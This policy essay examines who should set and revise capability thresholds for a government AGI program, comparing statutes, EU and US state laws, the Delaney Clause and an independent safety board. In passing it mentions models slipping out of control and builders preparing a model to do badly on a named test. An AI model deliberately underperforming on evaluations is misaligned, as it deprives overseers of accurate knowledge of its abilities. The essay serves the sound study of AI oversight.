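# Who should set and revise capability thresholds for a government AGI program

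## What capability thresholds decide in a government AGI program

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which specified duties begin. These duties can range from telling a superior to stopping training until someone with authority accepts the case for continuing. AI companies already include such thresholds in their safety policies. A government trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, would also need them, and would have to decide who sets them and who may revise them.

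A state-directed program has no higher authority to restrain it unless the state arranges for one of its parts to restrain another, whereas a company that sets its own limits is, at least in principle, subject to a state. Most of the difficulty comes from this lack of outside restraint. The people who train the model and the leaders whose success depends on its progress (the "builders") know the most about what it can do and also have the most to lose from a halt.

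### The proposal and the present state of things

The best-known proposal for such a program came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Commission wanted the program to have multiyear contracts and a DX rating, the Defense Department's highest priority for supplies. Both measures would speed up the work, and neither deals with when to stop it.

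The form of a government AGI program is not settled. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers the extreme case, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government might not have to nationalize any companies to do this. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept contracts for national defense, and a government could use it to claim so much computing hardware that none remained for rival training runs, though the Act's reach is disputed. Many of the people building AGI would then be company engineers working under a federal contract.

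In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each program cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, which would be some $100 billion today, but the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian. Their argument is about public trust and the danger of a militarized race with China, but it also applies to thresholds, because outsiders can hardly object when a program raises thresholds it has kept secret.

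The Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in late 2025, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an initiative building "the world's most powerful scientific platform". After a year it had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar resources. The order charged the department with accelerating AI development. But the mission's director, Darío Gil, said in a talk covered by MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* that the ultimate goal was to double the productivity of American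 research spending within a decade, which a program can do without building AGI.

The defense department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that existing programs would continue as before. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relied on Military.com, reported that the official term "super intelligence" covers the same technologies that the law already defines as artificial intelligence. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, has talked of harnessing the private laboratories' commercial lead (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*), which suggests that the office is more a customer of those laboratories than a rival builder.

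The department's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is closer to the subject. In the annual defense policy law, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish it by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). An earlier U.S. Senate (2025) bill called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The committee must write policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. It must also forecast how the technology and its use by adversaries will develop, and work out guardrails that keep people in charge of decisions.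 It has to meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and its authority lapses at the end of that year.

The committee is the only body in these American efforts with AGI expressly in its remit, but the law sets no capability threshold for it to enforce and gives it no power to halt anything. Every official the law names serves in the department that would use the systems. These efforts are therefore not a government AGI program in the sense used here. This evidence doesn't cover classified work or other governments, so some states may have set binding thresholds for themselves.

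### Compute, capability and risk

The easiest capability threshold to set is one based on training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, which serves as a proxy for the model's ability. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration reversed in January 2025, set one at 10^26. Training compute is easy to count and can be forecast before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

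A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold. It might name the ability to guide someone without training through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly states the probability and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Unfortunately, the more relevant measures are less reliable. Engineers can count compute almost exactly and test capabilities tolerably well, but estimates of risk from AI still rely largely on modelling and expert opinion.

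Capability thresholds come in at least two strengths. A reporting threshold obliges staff to tell others about a capability. A halt threshold, set higher, stops training or use until approval arrives. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a wide gap between them, so that warning comes before an emergency, and would also require reports at fixed intervals and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. The company frameworks that the paper cites as precedent varied between testing at every doubling, every fourfold increase and every sixfold increase. These checks start during development because a model can cause harm before it is released. A thief could steal its weights, the numbers that make it work, during training or internal use; staff could misuse it; or it could slip out of their control. A government program might never release its models,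 so a threshold that took effect only at release might never apply.

At the halt threshold, work stops until the builders show, through a safety case, that it can safely continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the builders, so critics don't have to show that the model is dangerous. Writers often call any halt threshold a "red line", but the term is more useful if kept for a prohibition that no safety case can lift. Permanent bans and halts pending approval need different procedures, and a drafter who confuses them will write the wrong rule.

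### Five powers in one rule

A rule such as "training stops if the model can do X" involves five decisions, and a government can give each one to different people.

1. Someone chooses the acceptable risk: which harms count, how likely they may become, and over what period.
2. Someone translates that risk into a capability level, by working out what a model would have to be able to do before the risk reached the limit.
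3. Someone measures the model. This includes choosing the tests, deciding how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and judging whether the result counts as crossing the line.
4. Someone decides what follows, whether that is a halt, permission with conditions, or acceptance of the safety case.
5. Someone changes the line when the evidence, the technology or the politics has changed.

In a company, the same management can hold all five powers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compared the heads of the leading AI firms with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and noted that the public and its representatives are uneasy about such concentrated power in both cases. A government program could concentrate power in the same way without anyone intending it. Under the law on the Steering Committee, one group of officials already has to plan both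 the adoption of advanced AI and the mitigation of its risks. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have one team, separate from the staff who manage the risk, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and have an oversight board approve or refuse the next step. A neighboring section of the same defense law, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), gives something like the third power to a team under the department's chief AI officer, who must have the department's major AI systems assessed by 2028.

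Dividing the powers does not by itself protect any of them. A legislature may set a strict limit on risk, but if the builders pick the tests, a weak test will let a dangerous model pass even though the legal limit has not changed.

### Which powers involve value judgements

These powers divide into risk assessment and risk management, a distinction drawn in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published this study in 1983 to examine how agencies handled cancer-causing chemicals and similar hazards. Risk assessment is finding out what harm an exposure is likely to cause, and risk management is deciding what to do about it in light of law, cost and public values. Assessment had four steps: identify the hazard, relate the dose to the response, estimate how many people are exposed and how often, and combine the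 results into a statement of risk.

The steps apply fairly well to AI. The hazard might be help with making a pathogen. The dose is the model's ability, the response is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the exposure is the number of people who have access to the model and want to try.

On this division, management includes choosing the acceptable risk and deciding what follows when a model reaches the threshold. Both require someone to judge how much danger is worth accepting for how much gain, and a doctorate in virology or machine learning gives no special authority to make that judgment. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Better measurement would not close a gap that large, because much of it must come from different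 views of what safety is worth.

Translation and measurement are mainly assessment, but not entirely. The 1983 report acknowledged that where evidence is insufficient, assessors have to choose among several defensible assumptions, and that this choice is partly a policy judgement. It recommended written guidelines, settled in advance, for making such choices. It also recommended that agencies keep assessment and policy judgements distinct, but it did not call for assessors and managers to work in separate organizations. Citing it in support of an independent technical body therefore overstates what it recommended. The argument for giving the powers to separate organizations has to rest on the builders' incentives.

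Changing a threshold can be a correction to the assessment or a decision to accept more risk. It is a correction if new experiments show that a test overstates what models can do. It is a decision to accept more risk if a model has reached the threshold and the program wants to carry on. Upward drift is a series of changes that raise or weaken thresholds as models near them, without evidence that the higher level is safe. It happens most easily when builders can pass off decisions to accept more risk as corrections.

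### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. First, somebody defines the risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models, which trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, given factors such as the number of malicious actors, their skill and the state of society's defenses. The analysts use these risk models to identify the ability at which the risk would pass the limit without new safeguards, and that ability becomes the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions then depend on the capability threshold, which testers can check, and the risk threshold justifies where it is set.

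Without that reason, thresholds can end up almost anywhere. In 2024, the three found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom how likely that was. As a result, a company may unintentionally tolerate far more risk from, say, hacking than from persuasion. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder to decide, once the model is finished and a competitor is close behind, that the risk is acceptable after all.

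They acknowledge serious objections to risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field, and nobody understands well why these systems fail. Risk thresholds also give developers a motive to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty makes plausible. They suggest using outside assessors, or having different people assess each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the total. For now, they would use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them. A developer could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax based on the risk estimates, if it had good grounds to distrust those estimates. This is sensible advice, but it creates a loophole whose size depends on who decides whether the grounds are good.

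The paper calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set the risk threshold. The harm falls largely on people outside the company who have no say in its decisions, and a regulator answers to those people and gains less from putting them at risk. This argument is about companies, and only part of it applies to a government program. The program's leaders are public officials, so they can claim some of a regulator's legitimacy, but they have the incentives of a developer. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to people who answer to the public for its safety and whose careers do not depend on the model, and holding public office does not by itself meet those conditions.

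### A worked example

Suppose a government will tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that someone uses the program's model to carry out a particular kind of mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that the chance of anyone making an attempt in a given year is 1 in 10, and that there would be at most one. The yearly risk is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so

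chance of success ≤ (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/1,000.

The capability threshold must therefore be set below the level at which an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, because tests err and models improve between tests. If training can raise that chance from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 500 before the next test, a halt threshold set at 1 in 1,000 takes effect too late.

The figures are invented, but the inputs are the ones any real calculation would need.

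| Input | In the example | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope, and the period | One kind of attack, per year | Political |
| Tolerable risk | 1 in 10,000 | Political |
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 10 | Technical, resting largely on intelligence |
| Chance of success at each level of ability | 1 in 1,000 at the limit | Technical |
| Test result that marks that ability | Found by experiment | Technical |
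| Margin below the limit | Unstated | Political, given a technical estimate of the error |

Some choices that look clerical belong in the political rows. If the 1 in 10,000 limit is split equally among four kinds of attack, each as likely as the first, the permitted chance of success for each drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that the model adds. If attackers would have succeeded once in 2,000 attempts without any AI, counting this way raises the permitted chance for a single kind of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. A rule can reasonably count either total risk or only added risk, so whoever writes it has to choose one and state the choice.

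The technical rows also leave room for disagreement. Honest analysts might put the chance of an attempt anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, which moves the permitted chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. A government program has an advantage here because the state has intelligence on hostile groups that companies lack, provided the agency holding it shares it with the people working on the model. But the chance of an attempt is also the easiest row to cheat on. An analyst who lowers that estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 raises the permitted chance of success tenfold, to 1 in 100, while the tolerable risk stays at 1 in 10,000 on paper.

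## What to fix in statute

A legislature could write any row of that table into law, but the case for doing so is strongest for the political rows. Voters elect legislators to decide how much danger the public should bear, and can vote them out. If the law doesn't set the tolerable risk, the officials who run the program, who want the model finished, will set it themselves.

### The case for a legal line

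Program leaders cannot amend a statute by themselves. In the United States, an amendment has to pass both houses of Congress and then either gain the president's signature or survive a veto. A president can revoke an executive order alone. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call this "the first living example of a compute threshold". President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after President Biden signed it, without having to show that the threshold was wrong.

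Amending a statute is also public. Anyone can read the bill, and members of Congress vote on the record. A leader who wants a higher halt threshold has to ask for it openly, probably when a model is approaching the existing one and the request looks worst. Congress can weaken this advantage by attaching classified annexes to defense and intelligence bills. A law for a secret program should at least require a public notice whenever a threshold changes, even if the threshold stays classified.

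Congress has stopped dangerous government work by statute before. In 1992 it attached a halt on explosive nuclear tests to a spending law. The law barred funding for any test for about nine months, allowed at most 15 tests between then and the end of September 1996, and banned testing after that date unless another country tested. The halt was hard to evade because it cut off the money and because seismographs detect nuclear explosions. A forbidden training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data center, so an AI law would also need someone inside with access and a duty to report. An AI law would probably include a similar exception for foreign activity, since legislators worried about a rival will want the halt lifted if the rival goes ahead. The strength of the halt would then depend heavily on who certifies what the rival has done.

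The obstacles that stop leaders from weakening a statute also stop anyone from updating it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) argues that updating may be the most important element of an AI law, because without it the law may soon miss the systems it was meant to cover. Few legislators can judge whether a virology test measures anything useful, and the experts they would ask include the people building the systems. Legislators therefore tend to base thresholds on something anyone can count, which so far has been training compute.

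Arnold and Bernardo partly defend that choice. They note that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is still useful even though 66 would have worked as well. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would use compute as a first filter and add capability tests. Pistillo and colleagues agree that compute is only a filter, and want a mechanism for updating the threshold. Legislators have tried several such mechanisms.

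### How existing laws change their numbers

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its provider. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A badly chosen threshold therefore does less damage in the EU than it would if the law relied on the threshold alone.

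The Commission must also amend the number "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change doesn't require new legislation, but either body can block it within three months or extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

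So far this procedure has not produced a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The text in force on July 27, 2026 still gave 10^25. A duty to act "when necessary" has no deadline, so the Commission can keep deciding that a revision is not yet necessary. A higher threshold might be justified, since a model just above 10^25 may no longer be especially dangerous. But easing the burden on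 national firms is a different reason, and a government with its own AGI program would have the same motive to raise the threshold.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review this definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, but it cannot change the number itself. Its review must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could check this. The law sets no capability thresholds. Large developers define their own in published frameworks, and may change them if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can see when a company raises its thresholds, but the law gives them no way to stop it.

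New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Governor Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorizes a new office within the Department of Financial Services to make rules implementing the law, but does not expressly authorize it to change the number. From 2028, the office must issue a yearly report, which may recommend amendments. The National Law Review described an earlier definition that also covered "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final definition omits this, so a distilled model can fall below the threshold while remaining nearly as capable as the larger one.

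The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give Congress the most direct control over thresholds. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the bill's 10^26 definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, that resolution would go to the president. The proposal was still awaiting consideration by the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, when Senator Blackburn became a cosponsor (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026).

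This arrangement would prevent a secretary from quietly raising the number, but also from lowering it after discovering that smaller models were dangerous. A statute could treat the two directions differently. The choice of the Energy Secretary is awkward too, because the department runs the Genesis Mission and has orders to accelerate AI development. The bill's evaluation program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That is reasonable for an experiment in testing, but if a halt threshold expired the same way, Congress could remove it by doing nothing.

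| Instrument | Compute number | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, after any recommendation in a yearly report |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 as an interim figure | The Secretary of Commerce; the president could revoke the whole order |
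| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not enacted) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Energy proposes; Congress must enact its approval |

None of these instruments would reliably stop a government program during training. California's law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies. Companies working for the program might still have duties under those laws, but mostly to do with plans, reports and disclosure. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring a halt, with fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules. But it prohibits deployment, which it defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a program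 that kept its model to itself could go on training.

A drafter can therefore borrow the amendment procedures from these laws but has to write the halt provision from scratch. The EU's procedure is the most useful of them because it allows changes within months and still gives elected bodies a veto. It needs a fixed date for review and a rule for what happens if that date passes without a decision.

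Arnold and Bernardo give three reasons legislators are reluctant to allow any updates: firms want predictable rules, agencies might extend their reach, and agencies might lack the expertise. They give the example of an agency overreaching by applying a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. Their remedies include regular reviews, adequate resources for the body that makes updates, and a purpose clause that limits what an update may do. In a government program, the greater danger is that this body will exempt the program's most capable model, so the purpose clause should mainly limit how far an update can loosen the rule.

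### How quickly a compute number ages

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then ability that cost C operations when the law passed will cost, after t years,

C ÷ g^t.

If C is 10^26 and efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute required after two years is 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. If it improves sixfold each year, the compute required is 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The table also includes a slower rate and other dates.

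| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations therefore allows more capable systems every year. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a training run just below the threshold produces a system that would have needed nearly 9 × 10^26 operations when the statute was enacted. This has the same effect as raising the threshold ninefold, but without a vote or any official having to justify it. The builders can speed this up, since finding more efficient methods is part of their job.

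The rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 results on two text-prediction datasets from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold rate is slightly above the range. The data end before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason. They also cover only text prediction, and efficiency at designing a pathogen or breaking into a network may improve faster or more slowly.

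Some gains don't show up in training compute. A model can do better with more computing time per question, and distillation moves much of the computing to another model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation threshold, which closes one gap. Neither definition mentions the computing used to train a larger model whose outputs trained a smaller one.

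The same threshold can also cover too many models. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed it, including some that prove harmless. Arnold and Bernardo point out that a law can make both errors at once, which harms both safety and the law's reputation. Firms complain about the harmless models it covers, while dangerous models below the threshold get no attention.

Writing a formula for the decline into the law in advance would commit the legislature to a guess. Legislatures can index payments to inflation because statisticians publish inflation figures every month, but nobody measures AI efficiency nearly as well. After four years, the slow and fast rates in the table give numbers more than a hundredfold apart. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, adjusted its dollar figures for inflation but, as Arnold and Bernardo complain, had no other way of updating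 its definitions.

A law for a single program can avoid most of this difficulty by covering every model the program trains, including small and distilled ones. California and New York needed a compute threshold because they had to pick out a few developers from a great many. A single-program law can still use compute to schedule tests, for example at each doubling. If those numbers become outdated, tests will be badly timed, but the law will still cover every model.

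### Test scores age too

The history of FrontierMath suggests that the statute should not define an ability as a score on a named test. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

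The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI (2026) released the corrected set in June, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across the whole collection. Some of the rise could come from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. But even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a model that solved all the others would have scored well above 5 percent, so most of the rise must reflect greater ability.

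Suppose a legislature had passed a law in July 2025 that required training to stop once a model scored 50 percent on Tier 4, which would have seemed a distant threshold. Within a year, lawyers would have been arguing over whether "Tier 4" meant the 50 problems that existed when the law passed or the 43 that replaced them. If it meant the original 50, officials would have had to keep using questions that the test's own makers had found faulty. Every strong model would then have passed 50 percent, so the program would have faced either a permanent halt or pressure to treat approval as a formality. A high score in mathematics is also weak evidence of whether a model can help cause mass deaths.

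Specialists wrote these problems and still got many of them wrong at first. A legislative committee would not do better, and correcting its mistakes would take an act of parliament or Congress. If the law names a test, the builders also know exactly which test to prepare the model for, or to have it do badly on.

### A zero-risk rule: the Delaney Clause

A legislature could avoid numbers by forbidding any risk of a certain kind. Congress tried this for food additives in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which prohibited regulators from treating an additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Such a strict rule was defensible because scientists at the time could not say what dose of a carcinogen, if any, was safe.

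The clause did not say how regulators should detect an additive in food, so its effect depended on how sensitive their tests were. Chemists in the 1950s could typically find residues at a few parts per million. By the 1980s they could often find parts per billion, and sometimes less. More extensive animal testing also added to the list of chemicals known to cause cancer. As a result, the clause came to forbid much more than it had in 1958, although its wording was the same.

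The clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. Residues in processed food could count as additives and so fall under the clause, while residues in raw food came under another provision that let officials weigh risks against benefits. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the National Research Council found that this difference could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use.

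Regulators tried to make exceptions for trivial risks, but the courts stopped them. The Food and Drug Administration approved two dyes for external use after estimating the lifetime cancer risk at one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the equivalent clause for color additives allowed no such exception. The Environmental Protection Agency then tried to permit pesticide residues whose risk it considered negligible, and lost in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

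In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the clause and required instead "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. This standard applied to both raw and processed food, and the agency had ten years to review the limits it had already approved. The House vote was 417 to 0, but the act still came four years after the second court ruling. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall 81-fold in that time. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, while saying that the mechanism did not occur in humans.

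Someone who mainly fears that thresholds will drift upward could reasonably count much of this as a success. Two agencies wanted to relax the limit and could not, because only Congress could change it. Congress's mistake was to set the acceptable risk at zero, which made the limit's practical effect depend on how sensitive laboratory instruments were.

An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. A rule against any model that gives "any help" in making a biological weapon would cover a model that explains basic microbiology, as a textbook does. Better tests would show that almost every model gives a little help. The builders would then have a reason to oppose better tests, since each improvement could shut them down, and officials might keep the program going by choosing insensitive ones. A zero-risk rule becomes stricter as tests improve, without any decision by the legislature, just as a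 compute threshold that nobody revises becomes looser as algorithms improve.

Absolute rules work better for conduct than for ability. A statute can ban connecting a model to nuclear launch systems outright, because officials either do that or they do not, and a more sensitive test won't change the answer. Dangerous ability comes in degrees, so the statute must either set an acceptable level of risk above zero or use a phrase such as "reasonable certainty" that someone else must turn into a number. Legislators may prefer the phrase, because few of them will want to vote for an acceptable chance of mass death. But the phrase leaves much of the political decision to whoever interprets it. If the legislature cannot agree on a number, it should at least require the interpreter to publish one and give the legislature time to reject it.

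### A drafting list

The statute should contain:

- The acceptable risk, as a probability over a stated period. The text should list the harms that count and state whether the limit applies to total risk or only to the risk that the model adds.
- The names of the bodies that set capability thresholds under that limit, choose and run the tests, and accept or refuse a safety case. Naming them protects less if the president can remove their members at will.
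- The default halt. Training stops when a model reaches a halt threshold, and also when a required test is late or the deciding body has not replied. Program funds should stop as well, and the halt should have no expiry date.
- The procedure for change, including who may propose one, what evidence they must supply, how long the legislature has to object, and what public notice they must give. It should set a date for each review and state which threshold applies if nobody completes it.

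Technical rules, which the responsible body can revise without a new act, should contain:

- The names and versions of tests, the scores that count as crossing a line, and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The statute can state what the tests have to establish and the largest acceptable chance that they miss a dangerous ability.
- Any compute numbers used to schedule tests, each with a date after which it lapses and testing falls back to a fixed calendar.

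The central clause could read: "No official may spend program funds on further training of a model that has reached a halt threshold, or has missed a required test, until the deciding body has accepted a safety case for that training." The clause covers missed tests because the builders could otherwise avoid a halt by delaying the test that would trigger it.

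## What to delegate to an independent technical body

A rule that halts training until "the deciding body" accepts a safety case is weak if the program's director picks that body's members, because the director would in effect be approving the program's own safety case. The usual alternative is an independent technical body, a group of experts outside the program's chain of command with its own staff, access and legal powers. The legislature would set the acceptable risk, and the body would turn that risk into capability thresholds, run or supervise the tests, and accept or refuse safety cases.

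### What makes a body independent

The rules for appointment and removal matter most, because a member who can lose her job over a vote will consider that when voting. In the United States, the president usually nominates the heads of such bodies and the Senate confirms them. Their terms end in different years so that no president can replace them all at once. Congress began building bodies this way in the 1880s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*.

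A program that pays for its own overseer can also control it by cutting its funding. Congress could instead give the body a fixed share of whatever the program receives. Half of one percent of an Apollo-sized budget of $100 billion a year would be $500 million. The drawback is that the body would grow with the program it is supposed to restrain. The White House could also exert control through a February 2025 executive order that told independent regulators to submit their significant rules for its review, so the statute should exempt the body's thresholds from any such review.

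The members cannot test a model themselves. They need engineers who can retrain a copy of it to bring out hidden abilities, enough computing power to do so, and the records of each training run. In a secret program they also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and revokes. A president who could not dismiss a member might still exclude her by revoking her clearance. The statute could discourage this by barring any approval while a sitting member lacks access.

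The last feature is whether the body's decisions bind the program, and existing bodies differ most on this point.

### A board created by Congress

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts able to judge a safety case. Congress would create the board by statute, because it would need legal authority to refuse the program permission. Its two most important decisions would be whether the program may train a large model at a new level of compute and whether it may use a finished model internally for certain kinds of research.

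The board would vote before training starts, between the main training run and the later stages that refine the model, before anyone in the program uses the model, and before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing. At each of these checkpoints, the technical teams would present a safety case, and they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any staff member could briefly halt a training run in an emergency, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The board could also order technical teams to report to it, and it would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as the contractors on site.

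She expects such a board to pause the program at some point, because researchers do not yet know how to write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's and she would not lower the standard to suit them.

She models appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised that committee but were not members, and their advice was not binding. Under her proposal, the experts would be full voting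 members.

A drafter should change three details before copying this design. When Hastings-Woodhouse describes who receives reports, she counts the board as part of the project's leadership, but an overseer should sit outside it. She also puts the team that estimates risk inside the project, so the board would depend on the program's staff for its estimates. It could decide what follows from a test result but would not control the test. Finally, she would let a simple majority approve new evaluation techniques, because she regards such decisions as reversible and lower in risk. But if a new technique is a weaker test, a dangerous model could pass it before anyone reverses the decision.

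### Whether the board can stay technical

A board that could stop the country's most important technical program would hold great power. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit that power by confining the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. The board could order a halt but not decide how to negotiate with a rival country afterward.

She doubts that this separation can be complete. Board members who worry about falling behind an adversary may accept more risk without noticing. Some uses of a model also mix the two kinds of question. If intelligence officials want to use a model for forecasting, the board can check whether it invents misleading predictions. But whether officials should rely on its forecasts depends partly on how adversaries would react to the country having them.

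Her own design crosses from technical into political decisions more plainly than either example, because it asks the board to set the acceptable level of risk. She suggests that the project might tolerate less risk of irreversible loss of control than of concentrated power. Deciding how much of each risk to tolerate is a political choice, and if the legislature makes it instead, the board's remaining work is much closer to technical.

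Strategic concerns would still influence the board's decisions. A refusal delays the program, and every member will know that a rival may take advantage of the delay. Withholding intelligence reports from the board would not solve this, because it needs them to judge the chance of an attack or of foreign spies stealing the model.

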